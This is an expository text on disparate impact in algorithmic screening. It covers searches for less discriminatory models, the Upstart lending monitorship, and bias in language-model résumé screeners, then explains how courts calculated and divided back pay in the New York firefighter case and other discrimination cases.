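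Laufer and colleagues show mathematically that reducing disparity must reduce accuracy only when a model is already very accurate, though firms sometimes argue that it always does. In the example of 200 applicants, define a screen's usefulness as the share of capable people it advances minus the share of others it advances. Screen 1 scores 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. A perfect screen scores 1.00 but selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B. Equalizing those rates with the smallest loss of usefulness means also advancing 20 of the 120 people who can't do the job, which lowers the score to about 0.83. Any screen that scores below 0.83 therefore has an alternative that is at least as useful and has no gap in selection rates.

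That alternative may be impossible to build, because it could require knowing in advance who is capable. The result refutes the claim that improvement is mathematically impossible, but it doesn't show that a firm could have found a better model. Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case quickly. A firm that knew everything about the population it selects from could feasibly get very close, but real firms have only samples.

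### Who should search, and for how long

Black and colleagues think that before a firm uses a model, it should have to search for an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity. Under the usual three-step test for disparate impact, claimants must find this alternative, even though the firm has the data, the staff and the model. But the firm must first show that its practice is necessary, and they argue that a model isn't necessary if a reasonable effort would have found such an alternative. On this argument, the firm would have to prove that it had searched.

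A duty to search for less discriminatory alternatives has some legal support. Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971) that an employer must show it had no acceptable alternative with less racial impact. The 1978 Uniform Guidelines told employers to look for alternatives when validating a test. But since 1991 Title VII has expressly placed the burden of demonstrating an alternative on claimants, so the duty to search remains a proposal.

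Under the proposal, a firm would need a process for each of four tasks:

- collecting or estimating applicants' group membership, and protecting that data
- measuring disparities before and after the model goes into use
- searching for alternatives and recording why the search ended
- deciding when to adopt an alternative, and putting it into use

A firm that lacked any of these would be presumed to have failed in its duty. It would have to make more effort if the disparities were larger, and it couldn't use money already spent on the old model as an excuse.

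Black and colleagues would also let claimants use a rejected model as evidence that the firm knew of a better option. Laufer and colleagues' experiments are a reason for caution. In 63% of their searches using one type of random forest, the model with the smallest gap on new people was among the rejected ones. A court should ask what the firm's tests showed about the rejected model when the firm rejected it.

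As long as claimants must show that a less discriminatory alternative exists, they need a way to do so without building a commercial model. Cen and colleagues propose training a set of small models with different penalties on disparity. The claimant plots each model's prediction error against its disparity and fits a curve along the best results. The curve has seven constants, so in principle seven small models are enough. Adjusting the curve for the size of the firm's model and training data gives an estimate of the best trade-off between error and disparity that the firm could have achieved. If the firm's model falls well short of that, a better one probably exists.

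The claimant would need test data, a small sample of the training data and the two size figures, but no access to the model. Cen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 artificial records, and the predicted curves closely matched the measured ones. They used far more than seven models, running each of 100 penalty weights three times. Several sets of constants fit about equally well, so two experts could draw different conclusions about the same large model. The method looks more useful for persuading a judge to grant access to the firm's model than for winning the case.

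A firm that does search needs to know when it can stop. Hays and colleagues compare the cost of training one more model with its expected benefit, which is the chance that it beats the best model so far multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The firm can't know either number exactly, but it can calculate an upper limit for each. The improvement can't be larger than the remaining gap. After *t* models, the limit on the chance of a better one, at 95% confidence, is

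1 − (20(*t* − 1) + 1)^(−1/(*t* − 1)).

The limit is about 7.4% after 100 models and 1% after 1,000. If the invented employer's best model has a 4.5-point gap, training one more model after the first 100 would reduce the gap by at most 0.33 points on average, equivalent to moving about eight interview places from group A to group B. After 1,000 models, the limit is about 0.04 points, or one place. The employer could reasonably stop there and show a court the calculation.

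These limits are deliberately cautious. In the experiments, the actual benefit of training another model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than ten. Following the rule typically meant training tens of models more than necessary. The extra training matters little when models are cheap to train. Hays and colleagues estimate that computing time for about four million small models would cost $165, but a lender with millions of records would pay far more per model.

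The rule covers only repeated runs of one training procedure. Even if an employer proves that more runs would be pointless, it could still find a much better screening model by changing the outcome the model is trained to predict.

### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart runs an online lending platform that uses machine learning and unusual data, including where applicants went to college. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center reported that using college data this way could disadvantage graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving institutions. Upstart disputed the findings, but it reached an agreement with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax examine its model as an independent monitor.

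Before testing began, Upstart had switched from grouping colleges by average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It had then adjusted the income figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to the same racial group had the same average as other colleges.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) found that the impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, the monitor's threshold for further investigation. It found no quantitative evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race. To look for an alternative, the monitor tried many combinations of the model's inputs and tuned its settings. It found a model with a smaller disparity but somewhat larger prediction errors, and thought Upstart could probably have used it.

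Upstart and the monitor, Relman Colfax, disagreed over how much larger those errors could be. Upstart averaged its model's error score over several portions of its data. Relman Colfax calculated that this average had a standard error of 10 points. If Upstart repeated the measurement on new data of the same kind, the result would fall within 10 points of the reported average about 68% of the time. Upstart had accepted that uncertainty when it adopted the model, so the monitor reasoned that an alternative whose average error fell within the same range should be good enough.

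Upstart compared the two models directly on each portion of the data. A hypothetical example shows how both sides could be right about the numbers. Suppose the existing model's error scores on five portions are 472, 486, 500, 514 and 528, and the alternative's score is exactly six points higher on each. The existing model's average is 500 with a standard error of about 10, so the alternative's average of 506 is well within one standard error. But a direct comparison clearly shows that the alternative is worse, because its error is higher by the same amount on every portion.

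Upstart's method is better for deciding which model is more accurate, because a portion of unusually hard-to-predict borrowers affects both models alike. But it doesn't show whether a six-point difference matters in practice. The monitor tested this by training both kinds of model on earlier borrowers and comparing them on loans made in early 2019. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on held-out loans from the earlier period but only 0.4 points worse on the 2019 loans, where it did better on two of the five portions.

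That result favors the monitor, although the 2019 loans weren't entirely new to the alternative, because Relman Colfax had used data from as late as 2021 to decide which inputs to remove. Upstart generally didn't replace a model for an improvement of less than one point. This also supports the monitor's case, because it suggests that a 0.4-point difference had little commercial importance.

Even so, the monitor's range is a weak basis for a rule because it depends on the number of measurements. Upstart normally used at least 15 instead of five, which would have cut the range to about 5 points. An alternative that was 8.9 points worse would pass with the wider range and fail with the narrower one, although the cost to lenders would be the same. Relman Colfax said the difference didn't affect its choice of model in this case. A tolerance based on lost revenue or extra defaults would avoid the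 problem. The monitor estimated the business effects and found gains for Upstart but possible harm to the lenders and investors that fund its loans.

Upstart never adopted the alternative, because it had updated its model before the analysis was finished. In the last report of the series, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor said that Upstart had accepted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, including testing for disparities before every update. The parties remained at an impasse over how much loss of accuracy to tolerate. Upstart said its lenders and investors were highly sensitive to accuracy, and the monitor conceded that a court might agree with Upstart.

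The monitor warned that a lender which insists on exactly equal accuracy will "rarely if ever" adopt a less discriminatory model. Developers have already tuned the existing model to score as well as possible on the chosen measure, so most alternatives will score at least slightly worse. This can be true even if equally accurate alternatives almost always exist, as Black and colleagues claim, because they count models as equal when they fall within a small margin. The whole dispute was over the size of that margin. Black and colleagues cite the Upstart search as a success.

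Other lenders have decided how large a performance drop to accept by looking at their existing standards. If a lender keeps using a model until its performance drops by 5%, it has little basis for calling a 3% drop unacceptable when the alternative would reduce a disparity. The hypothetical employer could similarly check how much year-to-year variation in accuracy it has tolerated in its current screen.

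Upstart also developed its own search method, adversarial debiasing, in which a second model is used to look for disparities in the first model's results and training adjusts the first model to reduce them. Citing cost, Upstart planned to use this method for disparate impact only when the impact ratio fell below 0.80. The monitor recommended using it below 0.90 and didn't check how well the method worked.

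### Language models that screen applicants

An employer that uses a general-purpose language model to read résumés usually can't retrain it. The employer can change the instructions in the prompt, switch to another model or, if it has access to the model's internal workings, edit how the model represents race and sex.

Early evidence supported correcting a model with instructions. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, gave real loan applications to language models from three leading companies and varied only the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. A Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than a white applicant's to have the same chance of approval.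 Telling the model to make unbiased decisions eliminated the approval gap and significantly reduced the interest rate gap.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that such instructions are less reliable in hiring. Simple anti-bias prompts worked when the model received little more than a résumé and a job description. They often failed once the researchers added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points between otherwise identical candidates.

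In these tests the models favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men, the opposite of the racial pattern in the mortgage study. An employer that assumed its screener was biased against Black applicants and told it to compensate could have made the disparity worse. Removing names wouldn't have been enough, because the models could infer race from details such as a candidate's college. The bias also didn't show up in the models' written reasoning.

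Karvonen and Marks reduced bias by changing the numbers a model computes as it reads. They gave each model simple artificial examples that differed in race or sex, and found the direction in which its internal values shifted between the two groups. When the model read a real résumé, they set the values along that direction to the midpoint between the groups and left the rest alone. If those values averaged 3 for one group and 1 for the other, every résumé would get a 2. Differences in interview rates fell to less than 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually to less than one, while the models' general abilities changed little.

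Directions found in artificial examples also worked on realistic applications, which is stronger evidence than a good result from a single prompt. But the method requires access to the model's internal values. Karvonen and Marks could edit open models such as Gemma and Mistral, but only change the prompts of commercial ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. An employer that rents a model through a vendor would have to ask the vendor to make the edit. The edit could also remove useful information that lies in the same direction, so the employer would need to check that the model still recognizes relevant qualifications.

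Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, and a prompt that worked on an older model may not work on its successor. The employer can repeat the test by running pairs of applications that differ only in signs of race or sex through its complete prompt, including the company description and any limit on how many people to advance. It should rerun it whenever it changes the prompt or the vendor updates the model.

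Passing this test shows only that the model treats matched applications alike. The invented employer's screener could treat every pair identically and still advance 30% of group A and 18% of group B, because it favors unbroken work histories and those are more common in group A. Instructing the model to ignore race wouldn't change that, nor would an internal edit that didn't affect how it uses work history. The employer would have to specify which qualifications matter for the job, try several versions of those instructions, and compare their accuracy and disparity as it would for any other set of alternatives. Hays and colleagues suggest that their stopping rule could also help developers decide when to stop trying new prompts, provided they draw the prompts at random from a fixed source instead of revising each one based on the last.

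## Estimating how many jobs and how much pay were lost

A better screen helps future applicants but not the group B applicants whom the invented employer has already rejected. To compensate them, the employer has to estimate how many it would have hired with a lawful screen and what those people would have earned. The suit over New York City's firefighter exams is a useful model because the court published almost every step of this calculation, which put lost wages at $128,696,803.

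### From failing scores to lost hires

The city used Exam 7029 to hire for the fire academy classes of 2001 to 2004, and Exam 2043 for the classes of 2004 to 2008. Applicants who failed the written exam went no further. Those who passed took a physical test. The city then used a combined score to rank everyone who had passed both, and called people in rank order for medical and background checks. A low written score could therefore eliminate an applicant, leave them too far down the list for the city to reach, or make them wait for a later class.

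Bernard Siskin, the federal government's statistical expert, estimated each of these losses. The trial judge used Siskin's estimates to calculate the lost wages in *United States of America v. City of New York* (Garaufis, 2012).

On Exam 7029, 89.9% of white applicants passed, compared with 60.3% of black applicants, according to the Second Circuit's *United States of America v. City of New York* (2013). The published figures imply that about 1,750 black applicants took the exam and about 695 failed it. Siskin's reasoning went like this:

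1. If black applicants had passed at the white rate, only about 176 of them would have failed.
2. The other 519 are "shortfall candidates", the people whom the gap in pass rates kept out of the next stage.
3. Some of the 519 would have failed the physical test, dropped out or been unsuitable. Siskin assumed that they would have got through at the same rate as the people who did pass the exam, about 22%, which gives 114 lost hires.

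He made the same calculation for Hispanic applicants and for Exam 2043. The city never reached the end of the Exam 2043 list, so he also estimated how many black and Hispanic applicants had passed but ranked too low for the city to consider. A larger share of that group would have become firefighters, because they had already passed the physical test.

| | Shortfall candidates | Lost hires |
|---|---|---|
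| Black applicants who failed Exam 7029 | 519 | 114 |
| Hispanic applicants who failed Exam 7029 | 282 | 62 |
| Black applicants who failed Exam 2043 | 165 | 30 |
| Hispanic applicants who failed Exam 2043 | 94 | 17 |
| Black applicants ranked too low on Exam 2043 | 95 | 42 |
| Hispanic applicants ranked too low on Exam 2043 | 63 | 28 |
| Total | | 293 |

Three of the four gaps in pass rates would have satisfied the four-fifths rule. Hispanic applicants passed Exam 7029 at 85% of the white rate. On Exam 2043, black applicants passed at 88% of the white rate and Hispanic applicants at 96%. Those three gaps still account for 109 of the 293 lost hires. The city argued that the court should apply the four-fifths rule instead of a significance test, but Judge Garaufis refused.

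### The city's objections to the 293

The city said Siskin was wrong to assume that every group would do equally well on the exams. Garaufis had rejected this argument in 2009 as raising only "metaphysical doubts" about statistics. The city had also failed to show that the exams measured what a firefighter needs, so it couldn't treat the lower scores as evidence of lower ability.

A more serious objection concerned the 22% hiring rate. The city argued that black and Hispanic candidates dropped out of the later stages more often than white candidates, so using one rate for everyone inflated the estimate of lost hires. Based on the published numbers, the choice of rate appears to have mattered a great deal. About 1,055 black applicants passed Exam 7029, and the city hired 104 of them, roughly one in ten. At that rate, the 519 shortfall candidates would have produced about 51 hires instead of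 114.

Garaufis answered that the city's evidence linked dropping out to a low position on the list. The invalid exam had helped put black and Hispanic candidates in those positions, so using their actual hiring rate would have carried the exam's effect into the estimate of the harm. This is a good reason not to use one in ten, but it doesn't prove that 22% is right, because the physical test also affected the rankings and some people may have left for unrelated reasons. The city, however, offered no estimate that separated these causes.

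The city also complained that the data left out its last class from Exam 2043, which started in January 2008. Siskin had finished his report two months earlier, and the city took a year and a half to disclose the new figures. He later calculated that including the class would have removed only five of the 293. The city's expert, Christopher Erath, got a much larger reduction on that exam, from 117 lost hires to 67, but he had also changed other parts of the method.

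Finally, the city wrongly claimed that the estimate would have required it to treat black and Hispanic applicants better than white ones. Even with the 117 lost hires added to the actual ones, the success rate on Exam 2043 would have been 11.8% for black candidates and 10.8% for Hispanic candidates, compared with 15.2% for white candidates.

Garaufis also had a procedural answer. By 2012 he considered the 293 settled, because he had relied on it when he found the city liable in 2009 and again when he outlined the relief in 2010, and the city hadn't challenged the method either time. An employer that doubts a shortfall estimate should therefore dispute it at the liability stage, even though it may look like a side issue then.

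### From lost hires to lost wages

To estimate the pay lost from the 293 jobs, Siskin first had to decide when each one would have started. He spread the lost hires across the academy classes in proportion to each class's actual size. The October 2001 class, for example, had 278 recruits, or 8.7% of all hires from Exam 7029, so he assigned it 10 of the 114 lost hires for black applicants.

He then used city payroll records to work out what an average member of each class had earned by the end of 2010. For the October 2001 class, this was $699,075. Some firefighters quit or take unpaid leave, and some of the people the city failed to hire would have done so too. Allowing for this reduced the average to $672,208. For ten lost hires, the total was $6,722,080.

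The city accepted the payroll figures and the allowance for people leaving, but disputed the starting dates. Erath wanted to place the lost hires in later classes, which would have meant fewer years of lost pay. He argued partly that applicants who did badly on the two disputed exams had also done badly on a newer one, Exam 6019, which he treated as a fair test. Garaufis had already found Exam 6019 invalid too, so he disregarded the comparison.

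Siskin handled delayed hires separately. He took the number of black and Hispanic firefighters the city had hired from each list and estimated how many would have joined each class if the exam ranking hadn't delayed them. He found that 68 of the 104 black firefighters hired from Exam 7029 had started late, by an average of about three and a half months. Across both exams and both groups, 249 delayed hires lost a total of about 70 years of pay and seniority. He valued the lost time at a new firefighter's first-year wages.

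The city objected that it had called other minority candidates for the earlier classes and that some of them had never finished the process. Garaufis replied that this didn't shorten the wait for the people hired late.

| Gross lost wages through 2010 | Black applicants | Hispanic applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Never hired, Exam 7029 | $62,202,409 | $33,754,299 |
| Never hired, Exam 2043 | $18,193,080 | $11,403,654 |
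| Hired late, Exam 7029 | $1,015,579 | $1,228,608 |
| Hired late, Exam 2043 | $487,987 | $411,187 |

The eight amounts add up to $128,696,803. Nearly all of that comes from the 293 people the city never hired, who lost an average of about $428,500 each. The average is high because the losses ran for up to ten years. The city could have avoided most of these losses. In 2000, before anyone had entered the academy from Exam 7029, an audit by the city's own Equal Employment Practices Commission found the gap in pass rates. The commission repeatedly asked the fire department, and eventually the mayor, to act on the finding, but neither did.

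### The back-pay formula

The $128.7 million was only a starting figure, because it ignored what the applicants had earned in other jobs. The full calculation is:

back pay owed = (lost hires × average earnings) − interim earnings + interest

**Lost hires.** The people suing have to prove the shortfall, usually with statistics like Siskin's. After that, each firefighter applicant only had to show that they took one of the exams and weren't hired. The city could then try to prove it would have rejected that person for a lawful reason.

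The city wanted to exclude anyone who had no high school diploma when the hiring list came out, arguing that they wouldn't have met the education requirement in time. Judge Garaufis rejected this as speculation, because some of them might have finished school if they had passed the exam and had a job to look forward to. Since nobody could know, he applied an established rule that such uncertainty counts against the employer whose discrimination created it.

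Claimants must also show what the job would have paid, including expected raises and benefits. Under Title VII, back pay can start no earlier than two years before someone files a charge with the EEOC. The Vulcan Society, an organization of black firefighters, filed its complaint in August 2002, early enough to cover every class hired from Exam 7029. If claimants get the job as part of the remedy, their losses stop growing when they start work.

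Courts disagree about how to value lost health insurance. The government wanted to count the premiums the city would have paid, which would have been simple to calculate for the whole group. Garaufis instead counted what each person had spent on insurance or medical care. That amount was zero for someone who had no coverage and no medical bills, but it could be far more than the premiums for someone with a serious illness.

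**Interim earnings** are the wages a person earned elsewhere during the period of the loss, or could have earned with reasonable effort. The employer has to prove both. Because the city had this burden, Garaufis also made it pay for the Social Security records that would show what claimants had earned.

The experts estimated average interim earnings for the whole group. Siskin used census data on black and Hispanic men in their twenties in the New York area who had some college education. Erath used the pay in other city jobs, which was higher and would have reduced what the city owed. Garaufis accepted neither average, because whether someone looked hard enough for work depends on what that person did.

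More people were likely to qualify for payment than the 293 who had lost jobs, so the court planned to divide each group's total among everyone who qualified. In a later order in *United States of America v. City of New York*, Garaufis (2012) explained how this affects the amount of a person's other income to subtract. Suppose a lost job was worth $100,000 and there were four eligible claimants for each lost job, giving each a gross share of $25,000. If one of them had earned $60,000 elsewhere, subtracting all of it would leave nothing. But that person had only a one-in-four chance of getting the firefighter job and giving up the other income, so the court would subtract a quarter of the $60,000, or $15,000, and leave an award of $10,000.

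In the same order, Garaufis compared losses and interim earnings year by year, though the city had wanted to compare totals for the whole period. Under the annual method, courts generally don't let a good year cancel an earlier loss, which matters for someone who earned little one year and a lot the next. Garaufis thought annual figures were closer to how people had experienced the loss, and he also needed them to calculate interest.

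**Interest.** A dollar of wages in 2002 was worth more than a dollar paid years later, so courts ordinarily must add interest to back pay. Workers don't have to prove they would have invested the money. The court applied the yield on one-year US Treasury securities to each year's net loss and compounded it annually. At a steady 2%, a $10,000 loss would grow to about $11,041 after five years.

### How the case ended

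In October 2012 Garaufis issued a final order on individual relief, and by August 2013 the court had identified 1,470 eligible claimants. The Second Circuit vacated the finding of intentional discrimination in 2013, but this didn't undo the back pay, which rested on a separate finding of disparate impact that the city hadn't appealed.

The parties announced a settlement in March 2014, and the court approved the final version in March 2015. The city agreed to pay $99,098,358. The Eastern District of New York's *Amended Monetary Relief Consent Decree* (2014) divides this into $81.0 million in back pay, $6.2 million for health costs and $11.9 million in interest. Individual awards varied, averaging about $67,400 per claimant.

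The back pay was 37% lower than the gross total from 2012, even though the settlement also covered wages lost after 2010. Interim earnings probably explain much of the reduction, since the city had the right to prove them for each claimant. But the parties also settled to avoid the cost and uncertainty of doing that, so the reduction doesn't measure what the claimants had earned.

Besides awarding money, the court ordered the city to hire up to 293 of the claimants, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Overview of the Case*. They had to meet the current requirements, including a new exam if the court found it valid. Those who joined would receive the seniority they had lost and the salary that went with it from their first day at the academy. Firefighters whom the city had hired late could also recover lost seniority.

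The claim of intentional discrimination never went to trial. In June 2015, Garaufis approved a separate agreement to resolve it (*United States of America v. City of New York*, 2015). In it, the city promised to recruit more black test takers and appoint a chief diversity officer, according to the Clearinghouse's *United States of America and the Vulcan Society*.

### Three baselines for the invented employer

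Siskin's baseline was a world in which black and Hispanic applicants passed the exams as often as white applicants. The invented employer could use the same baseline, but it could also defend at least two others, and the amounts owed would differ greatly. Each baseline below assumes that managers would have hired one in five of the additional people from group B. The employer has better support for this assumption than Siskin had for his 22%, because its managers hired equal shares of both groups.

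The last column assumes an average net loss of $40,000 per lost hire. For example, someone who missed two years of a job paying $60,000 a year but earned $82,000 elsewhere during that time would have lost $38,000, and $2,000 in interest would bring the total to $40,000.

| Baseline | Group B would have advanced | Lost advances | Lost hires | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B matches group A's rate | 1,200 (30%) | 480 | 96 | $3.84 million |
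| Equal rates, same number advanced | 1,008 (25.2%) | 288 | about 58 | $2.30 million |
| Corrected screen | 900 (22.5%) | 180 | 36 | $1.44 million |

Matching group A's rate makes sense if advancing more people from group B wouldn't have taken places from anyone else. A pass mark on an exam works this way, because any number of people can pass. For the invented employer, matching group A's rate would mean advancing 3,000 people instead of 2,520 and hiring 600 instead of 504. Claimants would need some evidence that the employer would have hired those 96 extra people, such as vacancies it left open.

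If the number of jobs was fixed at 504, the matching baseline overstates the loss. Group B would have made up 1,200 of the 3,000 people who reached managers, or 40%, and received about 202 jobs. It actually received 144, so the shortfall is about 58, the same as under the equal-rates baseline.

With two groups, holding the number advanced fixed reduces the shortfall by a percentage equal to the disadvantaged group's share of the applicants. Group B is 40% of the invented employer's applicants, so the shortfall drops 40%, from 480 to 288. This would have mattered much less in the firefighter case, where black and Hispanic applicants together were about a fifth of the people who took the exams. An employer that copies Siskin's method without noticing this could badly overestimate what it owes.

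Assuming equal selection rates and a fixed number of places is the natural choice when the old screen was unjustified and nobody knows what results a lawful one would have produced. This method keeps the total at 2,520 places and assumes that suitable applicants were equally common in both groups. The usual significance test calculates its expected figure the same way, which is why 288 appeared in the audit. The employer can challenge the assumption about suitability, but only with evidence that doesn't come from the screen it is replacing.

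The corrected screen could supply that evidence. A court setting back pay tries to "recreate the conditions and relationships that would have been" without discrimination, and a lawful employer would still have screened people. Garaufis reasoned this way when he required claimants who wanted a firefighter job to pass a valid new exam. He said they would have had to pass one if the city had obeyed the law.

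But a replacement is a sound baseline only if it is lawful. The employer hasn't yet shown that the corrected screen's remaining gap reflects ability to do the job. Until it does, using that screen to measure losses repeats Erath's mistake with Exam 6019 and might leave some of the harm out of the estimate.

This baseline also gives the employer a financial reason to choose a screen that leaves more of the disparity in place. Candidate X in the model search would have advanced 840 people from group B, which implies 24 lost hires and a bill of $0.96 million. Candidate Y would have advanced 960, which implies 48 lost hires and a bill of $1.92 million. The employer should therefore choose the screen based on job performance and disparity before it calculates the losses.

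The hypothetical employer has a fixed number of jobs and no validation study, so $2.30 million is the most defensible estimate. A good study of the corrected screen could lower it to $1.44 million, and evidence that the employer would have hired more people could raise it toward $3.84 million. If the records are unclear, a court may resolve the doubt in the applicants' favor.

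## Dividing back pay, jobs and seniority among applicants

Suppose the invented employer accepts that its old screen deprived group B of 36 jobs, the estimate based on the corrected screen, and that each lost job was worth $40,000. It then owes $1.44 million but doesn't know to whom. The estimate is the difference between two group totals, so it can't identify individuals. The old screen rejected 3,280 applicants from group B, or 91 for every lost job. Even a list of the people a lawful screen would have advanced wouldn't show who lost a job, because managers would have hired only one in five of them.

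Since the 1970s, courts dividing remedies among applicants have had to decide who must prove that a particular applicant was or wasn't harmed, and what to do when neither side can prove it.

### Presuming that each applicant was harmed

In *Franks v. Bowman Transportation Co.* (1976), a trucking company had discriminated against Black applicants for long-distance driving jobs. The trial judge gave them priority for future openings but no seniority for the years they had missed, partly because there was no evidence that each of them had been qualified and that a job had been open. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the judge had wrongly placed the burden of proof on the applicants. They had already proved a pattern of discriminatory hiring, so the company had to prove that a particular person who reapplied had not been a victim.

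*Teamsters v. United States*, decided a year later, also involved long-distance drivers. The trial court had sorted more than 330 Black and Spanish-surnamed workers by the strength of the evidence that the company had harmed them. Thirty received seniority from 1965 and four from 1971. The rest, for whom there was no evidence either way, received none. The U.S. Supreme Court replaced this sorting with the presumption from *Franks* for everyone who had applied after Title VII took effect. It reasoned that any one decision a company made under a policy of discriminating was probably discriminatory.

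People who never applied must also prove that they would have applied if not for the discrimination. The Court accepted that an employer known to reject a group can deter its members from applying, much as a "Whites only" sign would. But it rejected the government's argument that workers who now wanted a driving job must have wanted one earlier, because these workers were now being offered years of seniority with the job, while a new driver would normally have started at the bottom.

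Both cases involved intentional discrimination. In *Individualizing Back Pay Relief in Title VII Class Actions* (1992), Schachter notes that courts have also awarded back pay by the same methods in disparate-impact cases. If a court did so here, all 3,280 rejected applicants from group B would start with a presumption in their favor.

That presumption fits the trucking company better than the invented employer. Only 13 of the trucking company's 1,828 long-distance drivers were Black or had Spanish surnames, so discrimination was a likely reason for almost any rejection. The invented employer's screen advanced 18% of group B, and the corrected one would advance 22.5%, so most of the people it rejected would have failed either way. If group B lost between 36 and 58 jobs because of the screen, presuming that each of the 3,280 rejected applicants lost one would be wrong for more than 98% of them.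 The presumption is a sensible way to decide who must produce evidence, but a poor way to estimate how much anyone lost.

### Hearings for each claimant

Each claimant then usually gets a separate hearing. The claimant shows that they applied, the employer tries to show that it would have rejected them for a lawful reason, and the court or an official it appoints works out the claimant's lost pay.

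Hearings suit small groups. In *Kyriazi v. Western Electric*, a sex discrimination case with about 10,000 potential claimants, the court appointed four special masters, outside officials who help a judge with detailed work. According to Schachter, each hearing took two to three hours, and lawyers spent up to two days preparing for it. The masters produced 108 final judgments in about half a year. At that rate, they would have needed about 46 years to hear everyone. The parties eventually settled the remaining claims.

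The *Kyriazi* court also had to decide what to award if three women should have been considered for one promotion and nobody could tell which of them would have received it. The company proposed giving each woman a third of the promotion's value. The court ordered a full award for each.

Schachter argues that full awards should be the standard method, because back pay is supposed to compensate individual victims and deter employers from discriminating. Full awards give the woman who would have been promoted everything she lost, but they make the employer pay for three promotions when only one existed. Most appeals courts that have considered the question think this goes too far. One did uphold full back pay for a teacher who had a 50% chance of keeping her job, but she was competing with only one other person.

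### Pro rata division

When hearings can't identify the victims, courts usually divide a fixed sum pro rata among all eligible claimants. In the leading case, *Pettway v. American Cast Iron Pipe Co.* (1974), the Fifth Circuit warned that reconstructing many careers could lead a court into a "quagmire of hypothetical judgments". Dividing a total makes more sense when the group is large, the employer's criteria were unclear or the discrimination lasted for years.

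All three conditions applied at Lufkin Industries, a Texas manufacturer whose managers had wide discretion over promotions. Black workers had lost about 136 promotions, and the group seeking compensation had more than 700 members. Jones (2008), in *McClain v. Lufkin Industries, Inc*, explained that the jobs opened at different times and paid different wages, and that no hearing could establish who would have applied for and won each one. Her court told the trial judge to calculate the wages attached to each promotion and divide them among the workers. An equal division would give each worker a little under one-fifth of the average wages for a promotion.

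In *Hameed v. International Association of Bridge, Structural and Ornamental Iron Workers* (1980), a union had used unlawful criteria to choose apprentices. It admitted 22 Black applicants, 45 fewer than the 67 it would have taken if it had admitted them in proportion to their numbers. The appeals court capped the union's total liability at the losses of 45 people, and each claimant's award at what one actual victim would have received. If only 30 people came forward, the union would pay for only 30.

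Income from other jobs complicates the division. Shadur (1987), in *EEOC v. Chicago Miniature Lamp Works*, used an example with 700 lost jobs, a $6 million fund and 2,000 claimants. Each job was worth about $8,570 and each equal share was $3,000. Suppose every claimant had earned $4,000 elsewhere:

- The EEOC wanted to subtract the $4,000 from the value of a whole job. That leaves $4,570, which is still more than $3,000, so everyone would receive the full share and the company would pay $6 million.
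- Shadur subtracted only 35% of the $4,000, because there were 35 lost jobs for every 100 claimants. Each person would receive $1,600, for a total of $3.2 million.

If the court had known who the 700 victims were, it would have awarded them $4,570 each, for the same total of $3.2 million. Shadur's method is better because the company pays the same amount whether or not anyone can name the victims. The judge in the New York firefighter case later used the same approach. An appeals court eventually set aside the finding that Chicago Miniature had discriminated, but that didn't affect the back pay calculation.

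The Miami police case is the clearest example of how much full awards can cost. In 1992 the city used race to make two officers eligible for promotions they couldn't otherwise have received, one to lieutenant and one to sergeant. It passed over 23 eligible candidates for lieutenant and 12 for sergeant, and the police union sued on behalf of white and Hispanic officers. The trial judge gave all 35 a promotion, back pay, retroactive seniority and a pension payment, at an estimated cost of about $9 million. The two lost promotions were worth a little over $500,000.

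In *United States of America v. City of Miami*, Marcus (1999) wrote for the appeals court that the award was so excessive it amounted to a punishment. He ordered the city to pay each lieutenant candidate one twenty-third of a promotion's value and each sergeant candidate one-twelfth. The court's figures imply payments of about $11,400 and $21,100, respectively. More than 70 other officers had outscored the man promoted to sergeant, but they received nothing because they hadn't been on the list of eligible candidates, so the discrimination hadn't cost them a chance at promotion.

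In Miami, equal shares were a reasonable estimate of each officer's loss. The police chief chose among the eligible candidates after an interview, without considering their exam scores, so the court had no basis for giving one officer better odds than another. The invented employer does have a basis, because some of its rejected applicants scored just below the cutoff and others far below it. Dividing $1.44 million equally among all 3,280 would give each about $439. Someone who actually lost a $40,000 job would recover about 1% of the loss, while most of the money would go to people no reasonable screen would have advanced.

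### The New York teacher tests

In a long dispute over teacher certification in New York City, the court estimated each person's losses separately. A group of Black and Latino teachers sued the city's Board of Education in November 1996 over two tests that teachers had to pass to get a license and a permanent appointment. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Gulino v. New York City Board of Education* follows the case through three decades:

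- In 2003 the trial court found that both tests had a disparate impact but were job-related, and ruled for the defendants.
- In 2006 an appeals court agreed about the older test. It held that the trial court had used the wrong standard to judge its replacement, the Liberal Arts and Sciences Test (LAST).
- In 2012 a new judge, Kimba Wood, found that nobody had properly validated the LAST and that the board had violated Title VII by requiring it. In 2015 she reached the same conclusion about a later version.

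The board had required the test because state law mandated it. That was no defense, and the board couldn't make the state share the cost.

Black and Latino people were eligible for money if they had worked as teachers in the city's public schools since June 1995, failed the LAST, and lost or never received a permanent appointment as a result. Judge Wood appointed a special master to recommend an award for each of them. Each award had to reflect the chances that the person wouldn't have received a permanent post even after passing the test, or would have left before retirement.

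Suppose two teachers each earned $20,000 a year less than a permanent teacher for 12 years. The first had a 90% chance of appointment and would probably have left after eight years, so the expected loss is 0.9 × 8 × $20,000, or $144,000. The second was certain of appointment and would have stayed all 12 years, so the loss is $240,000. The board wanted the court to apply one average reduction to everyone, which would have overpaid a teacher like the first and underpaid one like the second.

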